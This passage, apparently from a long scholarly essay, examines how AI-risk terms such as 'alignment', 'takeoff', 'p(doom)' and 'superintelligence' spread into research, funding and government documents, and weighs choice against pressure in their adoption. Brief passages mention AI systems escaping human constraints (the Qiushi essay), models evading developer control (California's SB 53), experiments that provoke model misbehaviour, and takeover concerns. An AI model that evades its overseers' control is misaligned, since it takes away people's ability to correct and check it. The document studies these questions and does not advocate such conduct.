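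But a discipline can supply a word without having any say in its later use. Rostow took no part in the AI debate, and his word entered it without the criticism that economists had already made. Simon Kuznets, for example, had objected that the available national statistics did not show the sudden jump in investment that Rostow described. Karnofsky's definition likewise compares AI with past events without giving historians any role in the comparison.

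The forecasting terms are better evidence of exchange, because rationalists adopted a method along with the words. A forecaster looks up how often similar things have happened, then adjusts for what is unusual about the case. That method is syntax in Galison's sense. Tetlock also continued to influence how people used it. In 2022 he helped run a tournament on threats to humanity in which superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe well below the specialists' estimates. So psychologists have influenced how rationalists reason, as have economists to a lesser degree. I would not say the same of historians on this evidence.

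### How two communities came to share words

Machine-learning researchers and rationalists used to distrust each other's language. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who has long worried about extinction from AI, recalls in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that when "alignment" first appeared, many AI researchers thought it silly to say that a machine had intentions or goals. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he describes the adoption of "AI safety" around 2015 as an attempt to make the worry about extinction respectable by grouping it with problems such as self-driving car crashes. The attempt worked well enough that some people began to say "existential safety" because they felt "AI safety" had diluted the point.

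Some rationalists preferred "alignment" because "safety" had come to include other ethical and security problems. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of the two terms had heard that preference only from people in or near the rationalist community. Another participant, who taught a course on the economics of future technology at Smith College, preferred "safety" because newcomers understood it.

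Krueger dates the change to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. It could translate a word if a user gave it a list of fruit names and their translations to continue, but it did not reliably follow a plain instruction. Techniques that researchers called alignment turned models like it into usable products. A problem that many in the field had dismissed became central to their work, and they adopted the word, though often just to mean getting a language model to do what people want. The connotations of "alignment" and "safety" then swapped. Krueger reports a researcher saying, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

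The merger is visible in what researchers publish. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. These figures depend on the definition they gave the models, which covers aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems. They also found that 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, the usual evidence in machine learning. The field took much of its lexicon from people worried about extinction and its syntax from machine-learning researchers. In Galison's radar case, the lower-status engineers supplied the syntax. The pattern here seems to be reversed, because machine learning was much larger and more established.

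The vocabularies have not fully merged. *Foom*, a rationalist word for a very sudden takeoff, still marks its user as an insider, and *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, attributes the idea to "a small but vocal group". Researchers also disagree about what "safety" includes. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the term should cover every effort to reduce harm from AI, including bias and breaches of privacy, but finds that people in the field often reserve it for catastrophes from future systems.

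Machine-learning researchers and rationalists are therefore best counted as two groups that overlap heavily, mostly in AI safety research. They share words but accept different evidence. A historian who adopts the term "scaling laws" relies on measurements that other laboratories can repeat, whereas one who adopts "p(doom)" takes up a habit of stating beliefs as numbers. Anyone who claims that one vocabulary dominates needs to specify which group's vocabulary they mean. Outsiders may find the difference hard to see, because a researcher at an AI company can use both terms in one sentence.

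### Do everyday words carry unearned confidence?

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that speakers throughout AI use technically redefined words to evoke their familiar meanings, while keeping the option of retreating to the technical ones. They call this "glosslighting". It relies on polysemy, where one word has several related meanings. They call polysemy strategic when the ambiguity predictably benefits the speaker, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

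LaCroix and colleagues' clearest example is a well-known paper on getting language models to write out intermediate steps before answering. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'", despite its title. LaCroix and colleagues think such words last because they help everybody who repeats them. Researchers appear to have found something new, companies can distinguish their products, and journalists get a story.

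They also notice that an established word is harder to refuse than to use. For example, people can say that language models hallucinate without explaining anything. But if they say that models do *not* hallucinate, they will seem to be denying that models make things up, unless they first explain their objection to the word.

A weakness of the theory is that it needs a way to tell harmful ambiguity from the harmless kind. Physicists, for example, gave "work" and "force" narrow meanings without misleading investors. LaCroix and colleagues answer that the harm depends on the audience and on who gains, which is reasonable but leaves much to judgement. The confidence a familiar word inspires is unearned only if its familiar meaning doesn't fit the system. As AI systems become more capable, a word like "reasoning" may become a fair description of what they do.

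*Alignment* is a good test because its history is well documented. LaCroix and colleagues say the word suggests moral harmony between machines and people, while in practice developers measure narrow substitutes, such as how well a model satisfies recorded human preferences. Krueger supports them by listing several confusions that the word encourages. People treat a model that seems aligned as if it had been shown to be aligned, though nobody can yet show this. They speak of alignment as all or nothing, when it is always a matter of degree. They mistake following instructions for understanding human values, assume that present methods will work on much more intelligent systems, and suppose that solving the technical problem would be enough to prevent catastrophe. All of these, he points out, make the situation look better than it is. This is one person's judgement, with no count of how often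 people make each mistake, but Krueger is an experienced member of the community that popularised the word.

The origins of "alignment" fit the theory less well. The people who popularised the word wanted to warn others about an unsolved problem, and "the alignment problem" still sounds like a warning. LaCroix and colleagues note that programmers working on older kinds of AI would have called unintended behaviour a bug. "Misaligned" is arguably more alarming than "bug". LaCroix and colleagues also give no detailed case of a developer claiming moral harmony and then retreating to the narrow meaning when challenged, as they do for "reasoning". Their argument therefore holds when a company calls a finished model "aligned", but mostly fails when researchers use "alignment" to name a problem they have yet to solve.

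Confusion over the word "alignment" may arise without anyone planning it. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) describes "counterfeit boundary objects", shared terms that each side wrongly believes the other understands in the same way, whereas the parties to a genuine boundary object know that their readings differ. By one recollection from MIRI's side, MIRI and Russell made this mistake when they adopted "alignment" together, and only later realised that Russell meant giving AI good goals, while MIRI meant getting good outcomes by any technical means, including limits on what an AI could do. If specialists in the same conversation could miss that difference, a security scholar who reads that a model is "aligned" could easily take it as a promise about how the model would behave in a crisis, when its developers have tested only whether it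 follows instructions.

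## How far has this vocabulary spread?

If the AI forecasting vocabulary had become dominant, its words would be more common than rival words for the same subject. People outside machine learning and the rationalist community would use its words in their own work, opponents would use them to state their objections, and governments would write them into laws and declarations.

Of these signs, frequency is the easiest to measure but also the easiest to misread. Use by opponents is the strongest evidence, because it cannot come from agreement. Someone who has to say "superintelligence" to deny that it is near has accepted the other side's account of what the argument is about.

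### Why a word count misleads

A count of texts that use this vocabulary would include sceptics as well as people who accept the ideas behind it. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) gave a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. The host of the blog that published the essay introduced it with the terms "fast takeoff" and "FOOM", so a program that classified texts by those terms would group it with the forecasts that Naam doubts. The philosophical paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes both terms in its title from a leading argument that AI threatens human survival, but it argues against recent versions of that argument. (Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and power.)

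Many of the words also have other meanings. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted terms in the articles on OpenAI's website and found "policy" 143 times in 2017, more than in any other year up to 2025. OpenAI's researchers then mostly used the word for the rule by which a program trained on rewards chooses its next action, and its use for government policy came later. The article that used "ethics" most was about a new compliance officer who had once been Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer at Uber.

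Silva and Oduro rejected a keyword search because they had the same difficulty with "alignment", which can mean lining up two images. To measure dominance, a count would also have to record whether each author adopts, reports or rejects a term.

### What researchers have counted so far

No published study appears to have counted words such as *timelines*, *takeoff* and *p(doom)* across economics, history and security studies, or across policy documents. The closest studies count related words in a narrower range of texts, mostly written by computer scientists.

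Wilfley and colleagues covered OpenAI's output from December 2015 to July 2025, including 424 web articles. The 2024 articles contained "safe" and its variants 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. These are raw yearly totals, so part of the growth in "safety" may come from OpenAI publishing more. The ratio of "safe" to "ethics" within one year doesn't have that problem, and in 2024 it was about 98 to 1.

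Wilfley and colleagues found some form of the word "ethics" in 17.2 per cent of the 180 OpenAI research publications they reviewed, against 3.8 per cent of the web articles. OpenAI and outside partners co-wrote two of the three publications that used such words most. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that these partners give the company a reason to spell out ethical questions. If so, a weaker party can still change how a stronger one writes, at least in the documents they write together.

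Safety overtook ethics as a topic of AI research in 2025, when Silva and Oduro counted 1,282 papers on safety and 1,213 on ethics. Ethics had held steady at 5 to 7 per cent of all papers since 2020. But very little of the growth in safety papers concerned the future of AI. Of 2,182 safety papers, they classed six under strategy and forecasting, which is fewer than one in 10,000 of all the papers they examined. Another 28 dealt with controlling AI systems, deception by them, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risk. They gave each paper one main topic, and forecasters tend to publish in reports and on blogs, so the count of six understates how far the vocabulary has spread. Even so, the word "safety" has spread much further in this literature than the forecasts that first made it prominent.

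Safety and ethics researchers also seldom address each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 from the two main conferences on AI ethics. Words found almost only in the ethics papers included "disparity", "injustice" and "recourse" (a way to challenge a decision), while those found almost only in the safety papers included "catastrophic" and "backdoor". A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Only 32 papers attacked the other field outright, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely to do so as safety papers.

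The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample themselves, their first agreement was weak (0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their scores, which naturally brings people closer to the model. The broad finding is still believable, because a different method gave a similar one. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, and over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed inside one field.

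The safety vocabulary is now slightly the more common of two used in AI research, but it is some way from dominant, and ethics researchers can evidently publish at the main conferences without it. This evidence doesn't cover economists or historians. Other recent studies have different limits. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) counts words only in the safety literature, and *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) is a close reading of one founding text from each of three camps.

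Silva and Oduro's models were cheap, so a better study could run similar ones on economics journals, history journals, parliamentary records and UN documents. It would need to compare the new terms with those each field already had. An economist who writes "takeoff" could have written "growth acceleration", and in practice dominance means how often people choose one over the other.

### What governments write

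The most surprising official use of the vocabulary is in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party. In November 2026 it published an essay by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, roughly "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also wrote that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract that *Qiushi* put on its website eleven days later, repeats this sentence.

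jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of reactions posted on LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The same survey gives reasons for caution. Some Chinese readers take the phrase in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst", the essay may express the journal's own view and no change of policy, and it contains no call to slow down.

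The sentence also sits among different concerns. Before it, Qing Yuan (青原) discusses deepfakes, biased algorithms, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The text then turns to the gap between rich and poor countries, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. Qing Yuan complains that developing countries therefore have little voice in setting the agenda for AI rules, which applies the fourth test, who sets the questions, to states. An author can evidently borrow the rationalists' most dramatic idea while keeping priorities that few rationalists would have chosen.

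On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing US federal bodies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump also asked Congress to put the new term into law. On the same day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

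In the AI debate, superintelligence had meant a hypothetical system far more capable than people. The order applied the word to the systems of 2026, which Trump later justified by saying "It's not artificial, it's super". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in early December that some agencies still wrote "AI", although Trump had called people who avoid the new term "the enemy". A count of American government documents would now show an enormous rise in "super intelligence", but this would be almost no evidence of what officials expect AI to do. The order is also the clearest case so far of somebody using the power of office to impose a word on the whole subject. But the rationalists did not issue it, and they lost control of the word just as Rostow lost control of "takeoff".

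Lawmakers have adopted this vocabulary more selectively. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed at the British summit on AI safety in 2023, warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". European legislators repeated that phrase in the preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024. They used "systemic risk" in the binding articles, and presumed that a model carries it if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Such an incident can arise from a model evading its developer's control. That worry comes from the people who talk about extinction, and the drafters tied it to quantities that a court can check.

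People may use the same word to mean different things. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compared the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. The Blueprint treats discrimination as a matter of safety and asks for independent audits, while SB 1047 was about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could be safe under either document and unsafe under the other. Wang calls safety a boundary object for this reason, and warns that such a loose term can hide choices between its users' aims.

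Other official texts hardly draw on this vocabulary. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, is about "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems for sustainable development. The quoted phrase also appears in the title of a 2023 American executive order. At the 2026 summit in New Delhi, governments endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, contrasted with the focus on safety at Bletchley. The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, on AI supply chains, begin with mutual prosperity and call AI a "transformative force", without comparing it to the industrial revolution as Karnofsky did. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) reports a hand-coding of the AI strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union. One group of governments, the "Development Champions", presents AI mainly as an engine of growth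 and gives little attention to risk.

Officials tend to borrow from the forecasters when they write about losing control of AI, and to use the language of trade and development when they write about having more of it. *Compute* is an exception, which appears in the opening lines of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, between energy and semiconductor manufacturing. Governments can buy compute, tax it and restrict its export, so a word for it is useful whatever they believe about the future. Terms from machine learning seem to enter policy documents more easily than terms from the rationalists.

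### The rival vocabularies

People who reject the AI forecasting vocabulary have built several alternatives, which differ about where the danger lies.

Researchers in AI ethics speak of fairness, accountability, transparency and recourse, and they locate harm in the way institutions build and use a system. Silva and Oduro found that, in paper abstracts, safety researchers describe problems by what the model does, with words such as "attacks" and "jailbreak" (a trick that gets a model to break its rules), while ethics researchers name who is affected. Silva and Oduro argue that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who is defining it, and that harm to Black people should count as one.

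This camp sometimes fights over the other side's terms. Wang quotes Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, who asked at the 2023 summit whether an abusive partner's deepfakes of a woman were not "existential for her". The question was effective, but it left "existential" as the standard a harm had to meet before a summit would discuss it. When opponents use a term this way, it suggests that the other side's vocabulary is dominant.

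Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) try to avoid that trap in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*. They write about networks of power, the flow of capital, and "the Project of AI", by which they mean the effort of financiers and companies to arrange the world to their own advantage. They call arguments about what AI is, whether it is inevitable or how to make it safe "decoys" that draw attention away from who is gaining money and influence, and they say that critics who join these arguments help the project along. This is hard to test, because if the companies gain from praise and criticism alike, nothing said in the debate could count as evidence against it. It is easier to check their claim that from 2023 many academics and charities had to present their work as being about AI, for or against, to get funding.

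Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, offered the best-known alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative and remained under human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those products. Diffusion is slow because firms have to reorganise and institutions have to adapt, so a jump in models' capabilities need not produce a jump in the economy. They also prefer to ask how much power a system has to change its surroundings, rather than how intelligent it is. They recommend resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb shocks it did not predict, in place of forecasts.

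In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with Rishi Bommasani, developed the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume this will lead to superintelligence. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They want institutional reform, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence.

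Economists and historians already use the words "diffusion" and "institutions", so this is the rival vocabulary they could adopt most easily. Its authors also argue in their own terms, which critics who dispute the word "existential" mostly cannot do. Yet they explain their position by reference to two others, one of which is superintelligence, so a reader unfamiliar with the AI forecasting vocabulary would have trouble seeing what gap they were filling.

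### Is the vocabulary past its peak?

Some of the strongest complaints now come from people who expect AI to change the world. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that "AGI", artificial general intelligence, had stopped being a useful term. Definitions differ on whether AI must match humans or exceed them, whether it must do so at all tasks or only mental ones, and whether the test is doing paid work or learning as efficiently as a person. While AI was far from meeting any of these definitions, the differences didn't matter, and the term gave listeners roughly the right idea. If AI's abilities had then improved evenly, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time.

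AI systems have improved unevenly, so they now meet some definitions of AGI and are far from meeting others. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. Toner compares the concept to a cloud, which looks like one object from a distance and like nothing in particular from inside.

On Galison's account, trade can survive this much disagreement. But his traders could both see the salt shaker and the statuette on the table. Two people who forecast AGI for 2030 have no object to point at, and may believe they agree while expecting different events, as can happen with p(doom). In that case "AGI" is a counterfeit boundary object, so Toner's complaint is substantive.

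Toner's replacements for "AGI", however, come from the same vocabulary. For a turning point, she suggests naming a specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research, "which could lead to an intelligence explosion". For the idea that AI still has a long way to go, she suggests "superintelligence". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security, gives much the same advice: "AGI" is "not very useful", and "superintelligence" is better. One of Toner's readers objected that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing too, and the American order supports that objection.

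The vocabulary shows some signs of retreat. "Alignment" fell from 57 uses in OpenAI's web articles in 2022 to 40 in 2024, while "safety" rose more than tenfold, and the governments at New Delhi preferred to talk about innovation. But in the autumn of 2026 the vocabulary gained some of its most prominent users. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, addressed *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* to heads of government. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote it, as Stan (2026) noted in *The window for action may close*. RAND, which advises the American government, published a strategy for an "uncertain path to superintelligence", according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. The *Qiushi* essay followed within weeks.

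Prominent examples are poor evidence of how most people write, and without a proper count nobody can tell how use of the vocabulary has changed over time. Judging from the available evidence, though, the vocabulary as a whole had not peaked by the end of 2026. Individual words become less useful once AI is advanced enough for people to disagree about whether they already apply. This happened to "AGI" first. "Superintelligence" may be next, since forecasters use it for a machine that nobody has built and the American government now uses it for a chatbot.

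## Do scholars take up these words by choice or under pressure?

Nobody orders an economist to write "takeoff", so any pressure has to work through things that scholars want and other people control, such as grants, jobs, prizes, an audience, access to unreleased models, and a say in which questions forecasters answer. Researchers who have studied these incentives disagree about whether one community controls them.

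### The community that Ahmed and colleagues described

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues examine how people who fear a catastrophe from AI sustain themselves as a group. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to people in the distant future) and people who study existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The study grew out of work at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre.

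The research began in 2022. Ahmed explained in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of a philosophy podcast, that the team started from the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They then analysed four sites where the community recruits people and produces ideas:

- **Web forums and career advice** bring people in. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading about how to make them safer.
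- **AI forecasting** gives the community's expectations the form of dates and probabilities.
- **Safety research** often goes up on forums without peer review, and other members build on it very quickly.
- **Prize competitions** pay people to work on problems that a sponsor has chosen.

Members then move into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they keep contributing to the wider debate. Ahmed said on the podcast that the community has also created its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations. The pollsters tell journalists and officials what share of the public expects AI to kill everyone. Ahmed thinks such institutions were designed to work this way and does not consider it an abuse. Their quick acceptance of the community's ideas made Ahmed wonder how fragile they had been.

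Some people inside the field accept part of the diagnosis. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct and cites the study's findings that members rely heavily on trust and reputation and that a small group has outsized influence on policy. Its proposed remedy is to make researchers document their work publicly so that outsiders can read and challenge it.

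The study provides little evidence about pressure on other disciplines. Ahmed listed the members' backgrounds as computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics and some philosophy, a list without economists, historians or scholars of war. The study therefore covers people who joined the community, with little on scholars who stayed in their own disciplines and either borrowed the words or refused them. It also deliberately leaves out AI ethics researchers, so readers cannot tell whether this community is unusually close or whether most young fields look the same. Because the search started from one funder, it was also likely to find a well-funded network.

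The community may be less united than the study suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists, many of whom held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected, and concluded that the field is more split than outsiders may think. The sample is small, though, and specialists who disagree about takeover could still share a vocabulary, which is what matters here.

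The Future Fund closed when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt in November 2022. Within a year, the vocabulary appeared in a summit declaration by 28 governments. This is only weak evidence that the vocabulary didn't depend on the fund's money, because other funders carried on and ChatGPT came out in the same month as the bankruptcy.

### What it costs to stay outside

**Grants.** The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" at the same organisation, so applicants encounter the vocabulary in the description of what the money is for. American federal agencies show little interest in funding alignment research, so those who do it have few alternatives.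 Economists who study automation have more, because ordinary research councils fund such work. Governments have also become funders. The British government put £100 million into a task force on AI models in 2023.

Money can change what academics work on without anyone threatening them. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper in which Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explain why some language researchers took up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a model performs. They did so partly because students needed advisers, funders needed people to give grants to, and "there is free pizza". These researchers already had their own vocabulary for similar work, and some of their colleagues complain that newcomers keep reinventing existing methods.

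There is some evidence of pressure. Two academics who criticised the methods of existential-risk research reported that some members of the community tried to stop them publishing, largely for fear of offending funders who shared the views they criticised. They also thanked many other members, who had argued with them in good faith and improved the paper. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published a long criticism of the field's insularity that named Coefficient Giving, and this suggests that the funder does not punish every unwelcome argument.

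When Transformer reported on the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which pairs beginners with mentors, it was receiving about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier and was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. With so many applicants, employers can easily favour people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that strangers have to be vetted, unlike acquaintances. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a discussion on the effective altruists' forum, a public-health worker with over 20 years' experience recalled several people saying that former government staff were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. The commenter replied that public-health staff constantly have to make decisions under great uncertainty. This prejudice is a real barrier to people with useful knowledge, but it concerns their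 working habits rather than their vocabulary.

**Prizes** put the least pressure on scholars, since nobody has to enter. But they let sponsors decide which questions get attention, and a scholar who thinks a question is bad has no obvious way to win by saying so.

**Forums.** Anyone can read LessWrong and most people can post there. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, requires new members to have "significant trust" from existing ones, which they can earn by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The Forum's moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A scholar who wants to take part as an equal therefore has to write for the community first, in a style it recognises. This is the clearest case of a rule that favours fluency, although academic journals expect much the same of their authors.

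**Access to models and data.** Only a company's staff can study its unreleased models. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best systems, though some employees have little more access than academics do. Companies also control what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff looked for unflattering implications, and said it affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former OpenAI researcher said the company asked for much less evidence for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its drawbacks. Outside economists can describe the results in any words they like, but they see only the results that passed review.

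Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers of all kinds post drafts online instead, and safety researchers often use LessWrong. A historian who works through journals and books will usually enter the argument after everyone else has settled on its terms. Nobody designed this pace to exclude historians, but it puts them at a disadvantage that good arguments cannot remove.

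**The wording of forecasting questions** may matter most, but there is the least evidence about it. Nobody appears to have studied who drafts these questions, or whether an economist who finds one badly posed can get it changed. For example, a question might ask for the year in which AI will do every job better and more cheaply than people. An economist may want to reply that the list of jobs will change as AI gets cheaper, but the form accepts only a year as an answer.

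### A trading zone held together by ambiguity

Two sociologists, Anna Thieser and Gil Eyal, have applied Galison's term to AI safety. According to the announcement of their talk in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), they analysed 168 job postings from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. They found a network between academia, industry, government and charities that shows no sign of settling into a profession with clear boundaries.

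The job postings asked for conflicting qualities, pairing academic rigour with industrial innovation, independent thought with team collaboration, and technical expertise with good communication. Thieser and Eyal connect this with a tension in the work itself, since safety staff help to advance AI while trying to reduce its dangers, and some of their methods could be dangerous too. They call the result strategic ambiguity. Because nobody defines exactly what AI safety is, a company, a university and a ministry can each take part for its own reasons.

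*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 conference abstract with the same title as their talk, describes two more studies. One looked at how technical experiments make speculative dangers tangible, for example by provoking bad behaviour from a model in a small artificial setting. The other mapped who publishes with whom, and found that people with both academic and company credentials connect the two worlds. These people resemble the interpreters at the Brazilian steelworks. The abstract presents the ambiguity as productive rather than as a sign of immaturity or deception. LaCroix and colleagues take a less generous view of words with several meanings.

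The theory needs stronger evidence than the job postings provide. Advertisements show what employers choose to say they want, not whom they hire. Most employers of researchers, in any field, ask for independent people who work well in teams, so showing that the contradictions are peculiar to AI safety would require a comparison with postings for, say, climate scientists. The sample also comes from a single job board, whose staff decide which jobs count as relevant. Even if the organisations on the board trade vocabulary freely with one another, anyone who wants to join them could still face strong pressure to adopt it.

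The two accounts differ most on where power lies. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a community with definite moral convictions spreads them through its members and money. Thieser and Eyal argue that no one group controls the space, where universities, AI firms, charities and governments exchange different kinds of capital. A university can offer respectability, for instance, and a firm can offer salaries and models. In the typology, Ahmed and colleagues' account fits a subversive trading zone, and Thieser and Eyal's fits a fractionated one.

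The journal issue that carried Ahmed's study offers a third possibility. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the issue's argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications can print, and that the ability to shape talk about AI is itself a form of power. If so, effective altruists are middlemen and the companies are the stronger side.

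These accounts are partly compatible because they cover different relationships. A company and a university may bargain as equals over a joint research post while both expect a visiting historian to learn their language. Neither study examined scholars in the historian's position.

### The case for free choice

The best argument that scholars chose these words is that the people worried about superintelligence long had too little money and too poor a reputation to impose a vocabulary on economists. Yudkowsky founded MIRI about 25 years ago, and for close to a decade they worked almost alone. Krueger says that academics wrote them off as "very fringe" until quite recently, and Saphra compares the academics' attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone who wants to recruit them to a religion.

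By the time other scholars began to ask what would happen if machines outdid people, the rationalists had spent years separating questions that a newcomer would confuse, such as *timelines* and *takeoff*, or a system's capability and its *alignment*. They had published these distinctions free online, along with long arguments about them, and they answered comments. A scholar who didn't want to use their terms would have had to invent others and persuade people to use them.

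Events also persuaded some people. Ahmed, who does not admire the community, says that many sceptics on the community's fringes suddenly became concerned when ChatGPT appeared. Ahmed calls the release a marketing stunt, but the sceptics were still reacting to what they had seen a machine do. The vocabulary has also appeared in places the community's funders could not have influenced, such as the *Qiushi* essay on AI governance.

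This is a good explanation of how the vocabulary started, and for *timelines* and *alignment* it is probably most of the truth. But the claim that others had no words is true only of the question of what happens when machines surpass us. The rationalists reached that question first, and other scholars who adopted their words often adopted the question too. Ahmed points out that researchers were working on biased hiring software, and on face recognition that led to wrongful arrests, for years before anyone called themselves the AI safety community. Those researchers had words for the harms they studied.

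The other weakness is that words scholars first took up by choice may not remain optional. In 2010 a scholar could ignore LessWrong's vocabulary without consequence, but one who wants a grant from the largest funder in 2026 may find it harder to ignore, even though nobody's intentions have changed.

Some critics have responded by keeping a word and disputing the ideas attached to it. *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, accepts the word "safety" but argues that the prevailing technical agenda is inadequate, because only an approach that studies society along with the technology can limit the dangers. These critics could still make their case in one of the world's most prestigious journals.

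### Journals, ministries and the cost of saying yes

Economists can also lose by adopting the vocabulary. Jakub Growiec, a professor who has spent most of his career on growth theory, wrote "The Economics of p(doom)" with Klaus Prettner, about how AI might bring either rapid growth or human extinction. They presented the paper to other academics and then tried to publish it. Growiec described the experience in a LessWrong post titled *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*.

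One author's complaint about one paper is slight evidence, since good journals reject most of what they receive and rejected authors are seldom pleased. Still, it points to pressure against using the vocabulary, whereas critics describe pressure to adopt it. Journal publications decide whom economics departments hire and promote, so an editor who finds *p(doom)* unserious can hurt the career of a scholar who uses it. Growiec's readers discussed founding their own journal. One of them thought that "The Journal of Existential Risk of AI" would sound too niche and preferred "The Journal of Transformative AI", which suggests that the community knows its words can put people off.

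Each side would like the other to publish in its venues. In the comments on *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post that encourages researchers to write for journals and conferences, one participant said that other communities should adopt forum-style publication, "not the other way around". Another, who had just left neuroscience, found LessWrong far better than a journal because discussion there is public and immediate. Neither sounds like a member of a weaker group seeking admission, although neither can give an economist tenure.

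Economists have a further advantage outside the universities. The American president has had a Council of Economic Advisers since 1946, and finance ministries and central banks around the world employ many economists. Officials who want to know how AI will affect wages or tax revenue can ask these economists, who can answer in terms of productivity and employment. No comparable body of AI forecasters has existed inside government for nearly as long. Historians have no such council either, so what holds for economists may not hold for them.

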